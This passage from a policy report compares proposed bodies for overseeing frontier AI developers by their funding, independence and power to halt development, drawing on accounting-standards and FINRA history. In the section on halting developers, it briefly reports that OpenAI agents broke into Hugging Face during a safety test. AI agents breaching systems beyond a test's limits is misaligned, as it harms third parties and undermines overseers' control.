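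Hassabis does include such a transition, but only once the tests prove "effective and robust", and he doesn't say who would decide when they had. Developers would help design the early tests and control access to the models, so they could delay the proof without openly opposing compulsory membership. Honest scientists might delay it too. Nguyen and colleagues say the science of testing frontier models is still immature and any early results should carry only provisional confidence, which suggests the condition could remain unmet for years.

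A fixed date would give developers a better incentive. If membership became compulsory after 18 months whether or not the tests were ready, a developer that feared bad tests would have a reason to help improve them. But a model might then have to pass a poor test. To deal with this, the law could require developers to submit their models and pay from that date, and let the government decide later which failed tests should block a release.

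In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The evidence in this report largely supports that position. FINRA does its routine work under SEC supervision, while the rating agencies operated for decades with almost no supervision of their methods. A private body could still write technical tests for AI models, as long as the government continues to oversee models after that body approves them.

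### A private board beyond the president's reach

The law professor Stavros Gadinis takes almost the opposite view. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he expects a government AI agency to do whatever the White House wants, because nearly every federal regulator answers to the president since Trump v. Slaughter. His argument also applies to the Treasury-backed plan. He describes the proposed regulator as a body reporting to a Treasury official, whereas the July reports named the SEC, but the president could dismiss the leaders of either.

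Gadinis proposes an independent board to write safety standards and a group of auditors to check that developers follow them. The model comes from accounting, where the profession set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. For about 25 years the committee worked much like a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. After a reform in 2001, board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto who sits on the board, but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

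This history is a good argument for independent members and salaries. The board also needed governments, because the SEC forced the reform and national laws made the standards compulsory. A private AI board could write a rule requiring a developer to stop training a model with a certain capability, but someone with legal power would have to enforce it.

Politicians can also pressure a private board. In October 2008 the London board let banks reclassify some assets, which kept losses out of their reported profits. It skipped its usual public consultation because European governments were pressing for the change. No politician could dismiss the board's members, but the European Union could have stopped using their standards. An American president who disliked an AI board's standards could likewise tell agencies to ignore them.

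The separation from industry money is also less complete than Gadinis suggests. The foundation behind the London board has relied partly on contributions from large accounting firms. The American accounting standards board has better funding, since Congress gave it a levy on listed companies in 2002. But companies still hire and pay the auditors who check their accounts, so copying the whole system would bring back the problem of developers choosing their own assessors.

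### The plans compared

In the table, "strong" means an arrangement gives the regulated companies little influence over decisions, and "weak" means it gives them a great deal. "Unstated" marks terms missing from the published accounts. The last column describes American accounting, the type of system Gadinis recommends, because no AI board of this kind exists yet.

| Question | Hassabis's standards body | Treasury-backed proposal | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Nguyen and colleagues' plan | Accounting model |
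|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Weak: mostly the developers | Unstated | Unstated, but presumably its members | Partial: neutral money for specifications, company money for tools | Strong: thousands of listed companies |
| Who chooses the assessor? | Strong: the body runs the tests with federal agencies | Unstated | Unstated: it would certify auditors, but who picks among them is open | Partial: public-interest institutions test, but who assigns them is unstated | Weak: companies hire their auditors |
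| Who sets and renews the amount? | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Partial: multiyear agreements with companies | Strong: a separate foundation, with SEC review |
| What may the money buy? | Partial: staff and computing, with nothing on inspections or court cases | Unstated | Unstated | Strong: company money can't pay for specifications | Partial: the levy pays only for writing standards |
| Does income fall after an adverse decision? | Weak while membership is voluntary, unstated afterwards | Unstated | Probably weak: a member could leave | Partial: companies are bound until their agreements end | Strong: the levy continues |
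| Could it order a halt? | It could coordinate a slowdown, and later block releases | Unstated | No known power | No | No, regulators must enforce the standards |

Officials never published the Treasury-backed proposal, so its blank column may reflect secrecy more than poor design. The Standards Authority has less excuse for its blanks, because its founders could announce their funding terms at any time. They could also improve several of its answers without a new law, for example by paying two years' dues in advance and letting an outside panel appoint the chief executive.

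### Which plans could stop a developer

Only Hassabis mentions slowing development, describing "coordinating a slowdown" among developers "if deemed necessary". He doesn't say who would decide or what would happen to a company that refused. After the voluntary phase, the body could keep a model that failed its tests off the US market. That is a serious power, but the developer could keep training the model and using it internally.

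Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did so during a safety test. A body that could act only when a company wanted to sell a product would have had no role until after the break-in.

Even a private body with legal backing might be unable to impose a halt alone. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body may not exercise this much government power without government supervision. A halt could end a developer's main business just as suddenly, so a private AI authority would probably need a government official to confirm its order first. The authority could still prepare the evidence, and a law could require the official to answer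 within a few days.

Plans with stronger powers keep the decision in government. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). John Thune, the Senate majority leader, wants an office with similar authority, according to Gadinis. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend training as well as release, but the warning would often come from a verifier that the developer had hired. Thomas's charge on computing power would fund an authority from a broader source than any plan in the table that relies on developers. However, Congress would have to make the charge compulsory and give someone the power to order the halt.
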